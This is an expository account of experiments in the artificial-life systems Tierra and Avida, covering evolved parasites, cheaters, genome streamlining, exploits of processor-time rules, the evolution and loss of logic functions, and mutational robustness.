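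Ray called the contest between matching and mismatching templates a "bit-string race". The dissertation *Increase and Maintenance of Community Diversity by Positive Frequency-dependent Predation* later found a similar contest in Tierra between programs and a predator. The prey evolved templates that the predators could not find, and the predators' templates then changed so that the predators could find the prey again. Because the predator was designed by hand, the result is not evidence about how parasites originate, but it does support the idea that templates will coevolve once one program's success depends on finding another.

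### Hyper-parasites

A resistant host keeps the parasite out, while a hyper-parasite lets the parasite's instruction pointer into its code and does not return it. Ray analysed one such hyper-parasite, 80gai, which is the same length as the ancestor but differs from it in 19 instructions.

The ancestor's copy procedure ends by returning the pointer to whichever program called it. In 80gai, the procedure ends with a jump into 80gai's own reproduction loop. This makes no difference when 80gai copies itself, because the call came from that loop. But when a parasite calls the procedure, its pointer never returns to the parasite.

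The other feature is that 80gai measures itself again after every copy, whereas the ancestor measures itself only once. The parasite's processor first finishes the copy of the parasite that was under way when its pointer entered 80gai. The captured pointer then runs through the measuring code, which replaces the parasite's address and length in the processor's registers with those of 80gai. From then on, the processor makes copies of 80gai.

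A hyper-parasite can reproduce without parasites. When a parasite calls its code, however, the hyper-parasite gains the use of the parasite's processor as well as its own and, as Ray later illustrated, can produce two offspring at once. Ray compared the theft to a neighbour who rewires your electricity supply to the house next door while you go on paying the bill. The hyper-parasite takes processor time, whereas an ordinary parasite takes only information from its host.

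Parasites can't easily avoid being exploited by hyper-parasites, because they have to send their pointer into another program's code to use its copy procedure. Each parasite that reaches a hyper-parasite speeds up the hyper-parasite's reproduction, so a wave of parasites gives hyper-parasites an advantage over ordinary hosts. Ray reports that the hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction.

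### Social programs and cheaters

With the parasites gone, hyper-parasites made up the whole community, and most programs had close relatives as neighbours. Programs of 61 instructions then became dominant. Ray analysed one of them, 61acg, which can copy itself only if a similar program lies immediately before it in memory. Like other hyper-parasites, 61acg jumps back to its measuring code after each copy, but the marker it searches for is at the end of its genome, not at the beginning. The search finds the same marker in the neighbour's tail. The pointer lands there, runs off the end of the neighbour without executing anything important, and enters 61acg at the beginning.

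The processor of 61acg executes the last few instructions of a neighbouring program but goes on copying 61acg, and the neighbour loses nothing. Ray called these programs social because each one receives its neighbour's jumps and passes them on.

Ray thought the advantage lay in size. The social programs are 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor, partly because their markers have three symbols instead of four. Three symbols allow only eight patterns, compared with sixteen for four, but the programs can use some patterns for two purposes by relying on their neighbours' markers. Ray attributed the evolution of this cooperation to how closely related the programs in the community were. But the mechanism requires only that the neighbour have the right marker in the right place. Since the neighbour loses nothing by helping, a uniform population may be enough to explain the cooperation, without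 any special benefit from helping relatives.

Programs of 27 instructions then invaded these groups. One of them, 27aab, exploits the moment when a pointer passes from one social program to the next. If 27aab lies between the two, a pointer that runs off the end of the first program enters 27aab. The code of 27aab loads its own address and length into the registers, then sends the pointer to the second program, at a point beyond the measuring code that would have replaced those numbers. The second program's processor then copies 27aab by running the second program's own instructions. Ray's flow chart shows that 27aab hands the pointer back after changing what the processor will copy, although according to Messenger the cheater kept the pointer. The hyper-parasites had exploited parasites in much the same way, by replacing the address and length in their registers.

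The whole sequence, from the first parasite to the cheaters, took about a billion executed instructions, apparently in a single run. The evidence is stronger for the early stages than for the later ones. Ray describes the appearance of parasites as typical and says he had seen 79-instruction hosts become dominant in freely evolving systems. He names examples of the hyper-parasites, social programs and cheaters, but gives no figures for how often each evolved in separate runs. The code shows how these programs exploit one another, but not whether another run would go through the same stages in the same order.

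### Communities without mutation

Ray could also study these interactions with evolution switched off. The system saved successful genotypes to disk, so he could put chosen programs into an empty soup, set all the mutation rates to zero and watch how their numbers changed. When parasites were present, programs continued to evolve even without mutation, so he also had to require offspring to be identical to their parents. Parasites copy imprecisely and move pieces of code from one program to another, perhaps because they can't distinguish living code from dead or half-copied code.

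*Tierra's missing neutrality* reports that very few interactions between Tierran organisms involve more than two of them, so experiments with only two kinds of program leave out less than one might expect.

In a soup that favoured small programs, 45aaa and the ancestor went through repeated cycles. The parasites multiplied faster than their hosts while hosts were common. As hosts became scarce, more and more parasites had no copy procedure within range. Their calls failed, the failures moved them up the reaper's queue, and they died. Hosts then recovered, and the cycle began again. Ray compared the pattern to the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard model of predators and prey. With H for the number of hosts and P for the number of parasites, the model is

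dH/dt = aH − bHP

dP/dt = cHP − mP.

In the equations, hosts multiply at rate a and are lost in proportion to their encounters with parasites. Parasites multiply in proportion to the same encounters and die at rate m. The populations cycle because a change in the number of hosts takes time to affect the number of parasites. The equations match Tierra only approximately, because Tierran parasites crowd out their hosts rather than killing them, and the equations omit the limited space for which both compete. Ray pointed out the similar pattern but did not fit the equations to his counts.

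Programs can share code without harming each other. Ray cut the ancestor by hand into two incomplete programs. One, 46 instructions long, lacked the copy procedure. The other, 64 instructions long, had the copy procedure but lacked the loop that reserves memory and calls it. Neither could reproduce alone, but together they both reproduced and formed a stable partnership. Ray did not know whether any such partnership had evolved without his help.

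He also let self-sufficient programs of different lengths compete in pairs, beginning with one individual of each. Small differences in length mattered little. When a program of 79 instructions competed with one of 80 or 81, the pair settled into a small, exactly repeating cycle. Against a program of 82, the cycle broke down after about 4 million executed instructions into irregular fluctuations that favoured neither side. The shorter program gained a clear advantage only when its rival had 90 instructions, and a rival of 93 died out after about 6 million. The exception was a program of 89, which lasted less than a million but needed about 40 per cent more steps than normal to copy itself. These trials again tested individual genotypes, so they don't establish a general threshold.

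Larger programs should therefore disappear slowly from a mixed community. In his best-known ecological experiment, Ray put hosts of 20 different lengths into a soup and let them compete for 30 million instructions. Only the eight shortest remained. He then repeated the experiment with one genotype of parasite, 45aaa, added to the soup. After 30 million instructions, 16 size classes remained, including the parasite, so 15 of the 20 host sizes had survived. Ray suggested that 45aaa was acting as a keystone species, one whose presence has a disproportionate effect on the rest of its community.

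The difference is large, but it comes from a single moment in each of two runs, one with the parasite and one without. The paired trials show that a losing program can persist for millions of instructions before it dies out, so the parasite may have slowed the loss of host sizes without stopping it. Repeated, longer runs would be needed to tell whether it slowed the loss or stopped it.

*Increase and Maintenance of Community Diversity by Positive Frequency-dependent Predation* reports mutation-free experiments with predators that lived on processor time taken from their prey. Competing prey types did not keep coexisting when predators attacked each type in proportion to its numbers. They coexisted stably only when predators took disproportionately more of the most common type, which limited that type and let rare ones recover. An enemy alone is therefore not enough to preserve diversity.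 Since 45aaa uses the nearest suitable copy procedure, it would probably use each kind of host roughly in proportion to its numbers. Unlike these predators, however, it takes no processor time from its hosts, so the comparison is loose, and it remains unclear why more host sizes survived in Ray's experiment.

In the dissertation's experiments with mutation turned back on, communities under persistent, heavy predation were significantly more diverse than communities without predators. Program lengths also stayed fairly constant as the programs evolved, and the genomes kept complex structures that they would otherwise have lost.

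## Shorter programs and inflated size claims in Tierra

Parasites make progress in Tierra hard to measure, because a program that does well beside one neighbour may do badly beside another. Ray compared runs using two simpler measures, genome length and the number of instructions a program executes to copy itself once. Both fell steeply when every program received about the same processor time regardless of its length.

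### From 80 instructions to 22

Ray ran Tierra for 500 million instructions at each of eight mutation rates. At the highest rate, copying errors affected every individual in each generation, on average. Each subsequent rate was half the previous one, down to one individual in 128. Populations often died out at the two highest rates. Genomes shortened fastest without that danger at a rate of one individual in four.

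He then repeated the run at one in four, changing only the seed of the random number generator. In each run, the programs shrank to a certain length and stayed there, even when the run continued for much longer. That length was 22 instructions in one run, and 27 and 30 in others.

The ancestor takes 839 steps to make its first copy, and the 22-instruction program takes 146, so it is 5.75 times as fast. Part of the gain comes from having less to copy and part from copying each instruction in fewer steps:

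839/146 = (80/22) × (10.49/6.64) ≈ 3.64 × 1.58 ≈ 5.75.

The listing of the shorter program shows where the savings came from:

```
 0      0    start marker
 1-2         find the start
 3           release the finished copy
 4-10        find the end, calculate the length,
             reserve memory
11           store the start address
12      0    marker of the copy loop
13-19        copy one instruction, count down, repeat
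20      1    end marker, also used by the loop's jump
21           spacer
```

Of the 58 instructions that disappeared, 43 were markers. The ancestor has twelve groups of four markers, and the evolved program has five single ones. Two of the other 15 were spacers, and five calculated and stored the length of a marker group. The remaining eight kept the copy procedure separate from the main program by calling it, saving the working numbers and restoring them afterwards.

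The evolved program has no separate procedure to call. It stores its own start address before copying. When the copy is complete, a "return" instruction sends the pointer to that address instead of to a caller, and the program releases the copy and begins another. On the first pass there is no copy to release, so the release instruction fails and the program may move one place closer to death in the reaper's queue.

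The return instruction also made the loop faster. The ancestor leaves its copy loop with a jump that needs four markers, and its pointer runs through those markers in every round, although they do nothing. A return needs no markers, so each round takes six steps instead of ten.

None of this involved the loss of a useful function. Ray had written the ancestor to debug the simulator, and it could only copy itself. Evolution removed redundant code, some of which was there only because Ray had kept the parts of the program separate. This is clearly streamlining, but it doesn't show that selection would remove a function somebody wanted to keep.

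### Why some runs stopped early

The populations that stopped at 27 or 30 instructions had apparently reached a local optimum, a design that no small change improves although a better one exists. Ray (1995), in *Complex Structures*, suggested another interpretation. He evolved eight populations from an 82-instruction ancestor written in a revised language and compared one program of the smallest size from each. The larger programs generally needed fewer steps per instruction copied. In the table, the steps for a whole copy are the program's length multiplied by its steps per instruction.

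| Length | Steps per instruction copied | Instructions copied per round of the loop | Steps for a whole copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 3.33 | 3 | 143 |
| 35 | 3.49 | 3 | 122 |
| 26 | 3.73 | 2 | 97 |
| 24 | 3.96 | 2 | 95 |
| 23 | 4.96 | 1 | 114 |
| 23 | 5.04 | 1 | 116 |
| 23 | 5.09 | 1 | 117 |
| 26 | 5.19 | 1 | 135 |
| 82 (ancestor) | 8.39 | 1 | 688 |

The most efficient programs had evolved a technique that programmers call loop unrolling. In the revised language, each round of the copy loop does two steps of useful work: it copies an instruction and reduces the count of those remaining. It also needs at least two steps of overhead, to test whether the count has reached zero and to jump back, which makes four steps per instruction copied. If the program does the useful work twice in each round, it takes six steps to copy two instructions, or three each. If it does the work three times, it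 takes eight steps to copy three, or about 2.7 each. Each added repetition makes the genome two instructions longer, so the benefit soon runs out.

When all programs get equal time, however, success depends on how many steps a program needs to make a whole copy. Of the eight programs, the 24-instruction one needs the fewest and the 43-instruction one the most, so the larger programs do seem to have been stuck at local optima. The 23-instruction programs also seem to have been stuck, because they are the shortest but copy themselves more slowly than the 24-instruction program. Length alone is therefore an imperfect measure of how far evolution has streamlined a replicator.

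Loop unrolling occurs in more than one language, and also outside Tierra. *Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* describes an Avida lineage whose copying code grew by one line and then copied two lines per round.

### Changing the rule for processor time

Adami, in *Learning and Complexity in Genetic Auto-Adaptive Systems*, measured a Tierran program's fitness as the time it receives in each turn divided by the time it needs to produce one offspring. Suppose a program of length L receives time in proportion to L^p. It needs c steps for each instruction it copies and k steps for everything else. Its fitness is then proportional to

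L^p / (cL + k).

When all programs get equal turns (p = 0), a program can gain by reducing either L or c. When turns are proportional to length (p = 1), the length nearly cancels out, leaving about 1/c, so a more efficient loop still helps but a shorter genome does not.

Ray ran the size-neutral case, p = 1, for up to 2.86 billion executed instructions. Genomes stayed 80 to 89 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within another one or two million, programs about 400 to 800 instructions long took over. He never saw those populations move to a smaller size range or a substantially larger one.

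The formula gives longer programs a slight advantage even when p is 1, because they spread the fixed overhead k over more instructions. For the ancestor's first copy, padding the genome to 400 instructions would save about 4 per cent of the time per instruction. A full soup of ancestors needs about 300,000 steps to reproduce once, so the change in size took only a handful of generations. This advantage is far too small to explain such a fast change, and the cause remains unclear.

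When the rule favoured large programs, genomes usually grew steadily and levelled off in the upper hundreds. In one run they passed 23,000 instructions.

Longer genomes were not necessarily more complex. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish estimated how much of each genome affected a program's behaviour in a size-neutral run of 6 billion instructions. He staged contests between pairs of programs and treated programs with the same results as equivalent. A position in the genome counted fully if every change to it altered the program's behaviour, and not at all if none did. Genomes grew from 80 instructions to 526, but their complexity by this measure did not increase. By a refined version of the measure, the ancestor had a complexity of about 70 instructions and a 397-instruction program had a complexity of about 34.

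In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, Standish (2006) then tried values of p between 0.9 and 1. In his earlier experiments, values below 0.9 had shortened genomes. At 1, genomes filled with junk until a single program occupied more than half of the memory and had no room to reproduce. The most complex programs evolved at 0.95 to 0.96, and one was nearly twice as complex as the ancestor. It appeared within the first 50 million steps, though, and after 4.1 billion steps that run produced only simple programs. Standish described the work as a small pilot study. It suggests that a slight penalty for length may help complexity to evolve, but it doesn't show complexity continuing to grow.

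### A genome of 36 in a space for 72

The size-neutral rule can be exploited because the system measures a program's length by the memory block it occupies, and each program sets the size of the block it reserves for its offspring. At the end of a run of 15 billion instructions, Ray found a program, 72etq, with a genome of 36 instructions that reserves 72 places for each offspring. Since the length of a turn in that run equaled the block size, every member of the lineage received twice the time it would have received based on its genome's length.

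After measuring itself, the program doubles the result with a single instruction that shifts its binary digits one place to the left, turning 36 into 72, and then reserves memory. The copy loop uses the same number to track how many instructions remain. An ordinary loop would subtract one for each instruction copied and so continue 36 places beyond the end of the genome. The program avoids this by subtracting two for each instruction.

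Its loop is also unrolled and copies three instructions in each round, so every round has to subtract six from the count. The code contains only five instructions that subtract one. The sixth subtraction comes from an instruction that flips the last binary digit of the count. The count is even at the start of a round, so after five subtractions it is odd and its last digit is 1. Flipping that digit to 0 subtracts one more. After 12 rounds the count has fallen from 72 to zero, and the program has copied 36 instructions.

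Each round takes 18 steps, or six per instruction copied, compared with ten in the ancestor. Without the extra subtractions it would take 15, or five per instruction. The trick still lets the program finish the loop in fewer turns. The loop needs 12 × 18 = 216 steps, which is three turns of 72. An otherwise identical program that reserved only 36 places would need 12 × 15 = 180 steps, or five turns of 36.

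The arrangement works only if the genome's length is a multiple of three. With 37 instructions, the count would start at 74 and pass zero in the middle of a round, so the test that ends the loop would miss it.

Ray wondered how random changes could have assembled such code when every part seems necessary. In the discussion section of *Complex Structures* (1995), he noted that the repeated instructions appear in varying order, so the loop can't have arisen by simple duplication of the whole sequence. The doubling itself may have had an easier origin. A program that doubled its block but still subtracted one at a time would take about twice as long to copy itself but also receive twice the time, so it would lose little. A later change that doubled the subtractions would bring the full advantage. If the subtractions had doubled first, the change would have been fatal, because the program would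 have copied only half of its genome.

This route is conjecture, because Ray had not followed the run in detail and described only one program from the end of it. The listing is strong evidence of how the trick worked, but not of how often such tricks evolve. It does establish that a rule that favours neither short nor long genomes can still favour programs that occupy more memory than they need.

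### Programs with several processors

A different flaw in the allocation of time appeared when Ray and Kurt Thearling let programs have more than one processor. In *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life* (1994), they added an instruction called "split", which creates another thread, a processor with its own instruction pointer that works on the same genome. Each thread receives its own share of time. The hand-written ancestor had two threads, each of which copied half the genome.

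In one of the first simulations, programs seemed to copy their whole genome in two time steps, which should have been impossible even with the maximum of sixteen threads. The cause was a bug. A thread that executed "split" ended its turn early, and the system added the unused time to its next turn. The evolved programs split three times in a row, which produced eight threads, each with about three turns' worth of time. Tierra ran these threads one after another, so the first could copy the whole genome before the second began. The second thread released that copy as an offspring and made another, which the third released, and so on.

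Thearling and Ray first changed the system so that unused time was lost. This ended the trick, but it also penalized every split and so held back the parallel copying they wanted to see. Programs evolved no more than four threads. They then made the system switch threads after every instruction, which removed the penalty, and programs soon evolved up to the limit of sixteen threads.

The run with four threads also shows why a program may keep instructions that do nothing. When the dominant programs went from two threads to four, their genomes grew from 44 to 52 instructions, 15 of which did nothing. These idle instructions made the length a multiple of four, so the threads could divide the copying equally. The genomes later shrank in steps of four, to 48, 44 and 40. The 40-instruction program still had three idle instructions, because removing them would have left the threads with unequal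 shares of the copying.

Thearling and Ray (1997), in *Evolving Parallel Computation*, performed more than 60 runs. In nearly all of them, genomes shrank first and the number of threads increased afterwards. With higher limits, some programs evolved 32 threads, but more than that seemed to bring no benefit. The threads copied different stretches of the genome using the same code, because copying a block of memory did not favour specialisation.

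### Sensing in networked Tierra

Ray therefore built specialised threads by hand and tested whether selection would preserve them. *The Network Ancestor* (Ray, 1998) describes a program with a 320-byte genome that could send its offspring to other computers. Two of its threads copied the genome. Eight others collected data on different machines and compared them in pairs to find the one with the highest ratio of processor speed to number of resident programs, and the program sent its offspring there.

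A program had to choose carefully which machine to move to, because Tierra slept whenever a computer's user was active, and a program that moved to a sleeping machine died. On a network of 148 machines over 48 hours, Ray found 37 per cent asleep. But bugs in the early runs gave every program data on the same few machines and none on about 90 per cent of the network.

In those runs, the sensing threads disappeared. Ray (1998), in *Non-functional Sensory System*, describes a typical descendant that had lost the genes for both sensing and producing specialised threads. It had 256 copying threads, the maximum allowed, and in effect moved between machines at random. Despite these losses, its genome had grown to 4,352 bytes, of which it executed only 125.

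The outcome reversed after Ray's team fixed the bugs in late 1997. Ray (1998) reports in *Functional Sensory System* that sensing remained intact indefinitely. Programs kept between 4 and 32 threads of each kind and did not increase the copying threads to the limit of 256.

The bugs had accidentally created a control experiment, because both sets of programs started with sensing code but only one could get useful information from it. Ray gives no count of runs, though Blakeslee, in *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*, reported that the sensing threads had always disappeared in the previous year's tests. The contrast is good evidence that selection will keep a hand-built function that helps a program reproduce, even if the function takes up threads and genome space.

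The surviving programs evolved many different methods of choosing a machine in place of the original one. Several times, a gene was duplicated, the copying and sensing threads each used one version, and the two versions gradually diverged. Ray later reported in *Evolution of Complexity* that the sensing threads had split into two groups, which ran different code and did different parts of the task.

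## What Avida organisms keep and what they lose

A bug allowed Ray to compare useful and useless sensing code. In Avida, an experimenter can set up such a comparison deliberately by choosing which computations earn a program extra processor time.

### Cells, processors and rewards

Avida grew out of an attempt to make Tierran programs solve mathematical problems. As Ofria and Wilke recount, in 1992 Adami began monitoring the programs' numerical inputs and outputs. He gave extra processor time to any program whose output was, for example, the sum of two inputs. Some programs evolved to do simple tasks, but Tierra limited what he could do, so he and his colleagues built Avida to replace it.

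Each Avida program occupies one cell of a grid and has its own memory and virtual processor. It copies itself one instruction at a time, as a Tierran program does, and then divides. The system puts the offspring into a neighbouring cell or, in some experiments, a random one, and any program already there dies. Programs therefore compete for space, but they normally cannot read or alter one another's code, which rules out Tierra-style parasites. Researchers have added other parasites to see how hosts respond.

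The tasks in the experiments below are logic functions. A program reads in strings of 32 binary digits and writes out a result. If all 32 digits of the result are correct for a rewarded function, the program's processor will run faster. Avida checks only the result, so the program can use any method to reach it. The new speed takes effect when the program next divides, and the offspring gets it too. Ofria and Wilke explain that if rewards were immediate, mutants that performed tasks but never divided could take up the processor time and stop reproduction throughout the population.

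### When a task pays

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, calculated a program's expected rate of reproduction as

w = L × R / G.

L is the length of the genome, R is the product of the rewards for all the tasks the program performs, and G is the number of instructions it executes to produce one offspring. L appears because Avida gives longer programs proportionally more processor time, as did the size-neutral rule that Ray tried in Tierra.

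The ancestor had 50 instructions, performed no tasks (so R = 1) and executed 189 instructions per copy, which gives w = 50/189 ≈ 0.265. Suppose a mutant of the same length performs a task with a reward of 2 and executes 20 more instructions per copy to do so. Its rate is 50 × 2/209 ≈ 0.478, which is 81 per cent higher than the ancestor's. If the experimenter stops rewarding the task, the rate falls to 50/209 ≈ 0.239, and the mutant reproduces about 10 per cent more slowly than the ancestor. With a reward of 2, performing the task increases the rate as long as it adds fewer than 189 executed instructions per copy.

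The code for a task may also make the genome longer, and so slower to copy. The ancestor executes about 3.8 steps for each instruction in its genome, so 20 added instructions would bring G to about 265. If all programs received equal time, the extra steps would slow reproduction by 29 per cent, and a reward of 2 would leave a net gain of 43 per cent. In these experiments, the increase in L from 50 to 70 cancels the extra copying time, so the program gets the full reward.

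Lenski and colleagues rewarded programs for performing nine logical functions. The only logical operation among Avida's 26 instructions is "nand", which gives 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else. Programs have to build every other function from it. The reward doubled with each "nand" operation that a function requires, from 2 for the simplest functions to 32 for the hardest, EQU ("equals"). Because the rewards multiply, a program that performed all nine functions would run about 34 million (2^25) times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

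EQU gives 1 wherever its two inputs agree and 0 wherever they differ. It takes at least five "nand" operations, shown here on strings of four digits:

```
a                   0 1 0 1
b                   0 0 1 1
p = a nand b        1 1 1 0    answer to NAND
q = a nand p        1 0 1 1    answer to OR_N
r = b nand p        1 1 0 1    answer to OR_N
s = q nand r        0 1 1 0    answer to XOR
t = s nand s        1 0 0 1    answer to EQU
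```

Every intermediate result in this calculation is the output of a simpler function on the list. A program that performs XOR needs one more operation to perform EQU, plus instructions to move the numbers around and write out the result. The shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write for EQU had 19 instructions.

### How the hardest function evolved

Lenski and colleagues started 50 populations, each with 3,600 copies of the same ancestor. The ancestor needed 15 of its 50 instructions for copying, and the other 35 were filler. Each copied instruction had a 0.25 per cent chance of changing into another, and each copy of the genome had a 5 per cent chance of gaining an instruction and a 5 per cent chance of losing one. These rates gave an average of 0.225 mutations per copy of the ancestor. The runs lasted for the equivalent of nearly 16,000 ancestral generations.

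EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and it never evolved, even though those populations produced more genotypes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). They tended to become streamlined, with smaller genomes and shorter generations.

No single simpler function was indispensable to the evolution of EQU. Lenski and colleagues withdrew the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions, in every combination, and ran ten populations under each of the 36 schemes. EQU evolved at least once under every scheme, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall (34 per cent). When all the functions earned rewards, it evolved in 46 per cent of populations, a difference that could be due to chance.

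Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had biased the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They replied that the theory of evolution requires such steps, and that the populations without them had failed to evolve EQU. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it also means that the evolution of EQU depended on the experimenters' choice to reward both EQU itself and enough of the functions that lead to it.

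Since Avida can record every ancestor of a program, the team could trace how EQU arose. In the population they studied most closely, it appeared at the 111th genetic change on the line of descent. Of those 111 changes, 45 raised the rate of reproduction, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. Most of the 18 reduced the rate by less than 3 per cent, but two reduced it by more than half.

One of the two harmful steps, a mutation that destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, came immediately before EQU. Only two programs ever had the resulting genotype. The next mutation in that lineage produced EQU and destroyed AND. Counting only the rewards, the first mutation halved the program's speed, and the second multiplied it by 32 and divided it by 4, so the two together made the program four times as fast. EQU depended on the mutation that destroyed NAND. When the researchers restored the old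 instruction in the first program to perform EQU, the program could no longer perform it. They found harmful mutations just before EQU in five of the 23 populations, and in three of these EQU depended on the harmful mutation.

The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and 35 of them were essential to the function: replacing any one with a blank destroyed it. Twenty-two of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. EQU was therefore easy to break, but it lasted to the end of the run because copies without it lost so much processor time that they left few descendants.

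In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that completed EQU destroyed at least one simpler function, and in 13 it made copying less efficient. Twenty of these mutations would have been harmful if EQU had not been rewarded. In Tierra, selection mostly removed code and sped up copying, but in Avida it favoured a function that slowed copying, because the reward more than made up for the delay.

### What happens when the reward stops

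An unrewarded function, like any code that no longer helps a program reproduce, can disappear through selection or passively, through accumulated copying errors. Selection may favour the loss because the function wastes time or because its code gets in the way of something more useful. Selective and passive loss have the same result, so comparing the first and last programs can't show which occurred.

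Ostrowski (2005), in *Adaptation and Specialization in Biological and Digital Organisms*, separated the two processes in an experiment that she, Ofria and Lenski also published as a paper in 2007. She evolved ten programs under a scheme that rewarded all nine functions. Each performed six to nine of them, including EQU. From each program she then founded ten populations in which programs earned processor time only for EQU, every time they performed it. The mutation rate was 0.1 per copy of the genome.

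At the end of each run, Ostrowski traced the line of descent of the most common program and identified the mutations that had permanently removed a function. She compared each mutant's reproductive rate with its parent's in the environment where only EQU was rewarded. If the mutant reproduced faster, she attributed the loss to selection. If it reproduced at the same rate or more slowly, she counted the loss as passive, since the mutation must have spread by chance or alongside a beneficial one.

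Her measurements depended on assessing a program's speed correctly. Avida can do this by running the program in an isolated test environment, but organisms in another experiment evolved to evade this kind of test.

All 100 populations evolved to reproduce faster. Most lost several functions, but only seven lost every function except EQU. Ostrowski's counts total 470 mutations that removed a function across the ten ancestors. Most of these losses were passive, since 303 of the mutations (64 per cent) were neutral or harmful and 167 (36 per cent) were beneficial. But only 24 per cent of the other mutations on the lines of descent were beneficial, so beneficial mutations were overrepresented among the losses. The excess appeared in the descendants of eight of the ten ancestors and was statistically significant in seven.

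The count is good evidence that both processes operated. It does not show how often a program benefited simply from losing useless code, because Ostrowski classed a loss as selected even if the same mutation had helped by improving EQU. Her method may also have understated the role of selection, because when a program lost a function more than once, she counted only the last loss, and later mutations are less likely to be beneficial.

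The share of passive losses probably also depends on Avida's size-neutral rule, because a program gains little from losing useless code under that rule. If all programs received equal time, selection should account for more of the losses.

A lower mutation rate slowed the losses but did not prevent them. Ostrowski repeated the experiment at 0.01 and 0.3 mutations per copy, and adjusted the run lengths so that each lineage accumulated about the same number of mutations. The average run had 1.92 selected and 2.76 passive losses at the rate of 0.01, and 1.38 selected and 3.20 passive losses at 0.3. The selected share of the losses fell only from about 41 to 30 per cent when the mutation rate was thirty times higher.

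### Functions that survive without a reward

Some unrewarded functions persisted. All ten populations descended from one of Ostrowski's ancestral organisms kept OR, and all ten from another kept both AND and OR. To test whether mutation had had too little time to destroy these functions, she ran ten more populations from the second ancestor without rewarding anything, not even EQU. Every function disappeared in all ten, so lack of time was not the explanation.

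The surviving functions shared code with EQU. Ostrowski blanked out each instruction of the ancestors in turn and recorded which functions stopped working. In the ancestor whose descendants always kept OR, every instruction needed for OR was also needed for EQU, so any single change that broke OR broke EQU too. Across all ten ancestors, functions that shared all their instructions with EQU were the most likely to survive, and the chance of survival fell rapidly as the number of unshared instructions grew.

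Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015), in *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, then tested how strong this protection was. They took the two ancestors just described, here called A and B, and rewarded one function while either ignoring a second function or deducting processor time for it. They ran 100 populations for each combination. The last two columns show how many populations lost the second function.

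| Ancestor | Rewarded function | Second function | Lost when ignored | Lost when penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | EQU | OR | 3 | 100 |
| A | OR | EQU | 100 | 100 |
| B | EQU | OR | 2 | 100 |
| B | OR | EQU | 100 | 100 |
| B | EQU | AND | 1 | 47 |
| B | AND | EQU | 100 | 100 |

Rewarding EQU also preserved OR, because OR's code was a subset of EQU's. EQU always disappeared when OR was rewarded instead, since that reward did not preserve the additional code that only EQU needed.

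Populations penalized for performing AND usually lost it and kept EQU, but 53 continued to perform AND, partly because a program that performed both functions still gained processor time. Each performance of EQU added 5 to the multiplier that set this time, and each performance of AND subtracted 2, for a net gain of 3. A program would have gained more by dropping AND, but few mutations removed AND and left EQU intact. Ostrowski and colleagues examined the mutations responsible for the loss of AND in 46 populations. In 27 of them, two mutations had occurred in the same copy, although chance alone would produce such double mutations in only about 5 per cent of the steps on a line of descent.

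Unexpectedly, populations that evolved under the penalty ended up performing EQU more often than those that evolved without it (343 times per copy on average, against 261). They also reproduced faster when the researchers tested them without the penalty. Of the 46 mutations that removed AND, 32 would have been harmful without the penalty. The penalty thus let populations reach better programs through mutations that selection for EQU alone tended to eliminate.

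Performing a function hundreds of times per copy makes each copy take much longer. But the reward grew with every repetition, so a program that went from performing EQU once to performing it 100 times received 100 times as much processor time, and gained an advantage unless its copying cycle also became 100 times as long. The descendants of ancestor B spent more time on logic functions than those of ancestor A, and completed only about 2,800 generations in the time that A's descendants completed 11,200. Selection in Avida preserves whatever increases the number of copies a program leaves over time, so a function lasts while it has this effect or while its code is necessary for another function that does.

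### When the slower copier wins

So far the measure of success has been how fast a program produces offspring, regardless of how many of them work. This omission hardly matters at low mutation rates, because nearly all copies are perfect. When most copies contain errors, a program that copies itself more slowly can outcompete a faster one if its mutated offspring are more likely to survive.

Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, illustrated this with two strains in which every mutation is either harmless or fatal. One in ten mutated offspring of strain A survives, compared with one in five for strain B, and their descendants inherit these chances. Suppose A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as B, and let m be the fraction of copies that contain a mutation. In the time B takes to make one copy, the average number of working offspring is

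A: 1.5 × (1 − m + 0.1m)

B: 1 − m + 0.2m.

| Fraction of copies with a mutation | Working offspring of A | Working offspring of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.37 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

A outcompetes B until about 91 per cent of copies contain a mutation. Above that rate, most of the extra offspring A produces by being faster are dead, and B wins.

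In 2001, Wilke, Adami and three colleagues published an experiment that tested whether this happens in Avida. They founded two populations from each of 40 different ancestors, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. After 1,000 generations, the programs from the low-mutation populations tended to copy themselves faster. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the low-mutation program was more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart, and in two of those more than ten times as fast.

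The team then had the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete directly at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the faster program won at low mutation rates and the slower one drove it to extinction at high rates. This was a demanding test because these pairs had the largest gaps in speed. In one pair that Wilke and Adami plotted, the slower program gained the advantage at about 1.25 mutations per copy. They could predict this point from how quickly each strain's average reproductive rate fell as mutations became more frequent.

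A more general version of the calculation shows how high the mutation rate has to be. If a strain copies itself at speed σ, a copy has μ mutations on average, and a fraction α of mutations are fatal, the strain grows at a rate of σe^(−αμ). The slower strain B therefore wins when

μ > ln(σ_A/σ_B) / (α_A − α_B).

In Wilke and Adami's example, organism A copies itself 10 per cent faster than organism B, but 40 per cent of A's mutations are fatal, compared with 20 per cent of B's. B wins above 0.48 mutations per copy. If A were 50 per cent faster, B would need more than two mutations per copy to win. At the rate of 0.1 per copy that Ostrowski mostly used, B's robustness to mutation would give it an advantage of only about 2 per cent, which almost any difference in speed would outweigh. The fastest copier can lose, but robustness is a minor advantage at error rates like those in most of these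 experiments.

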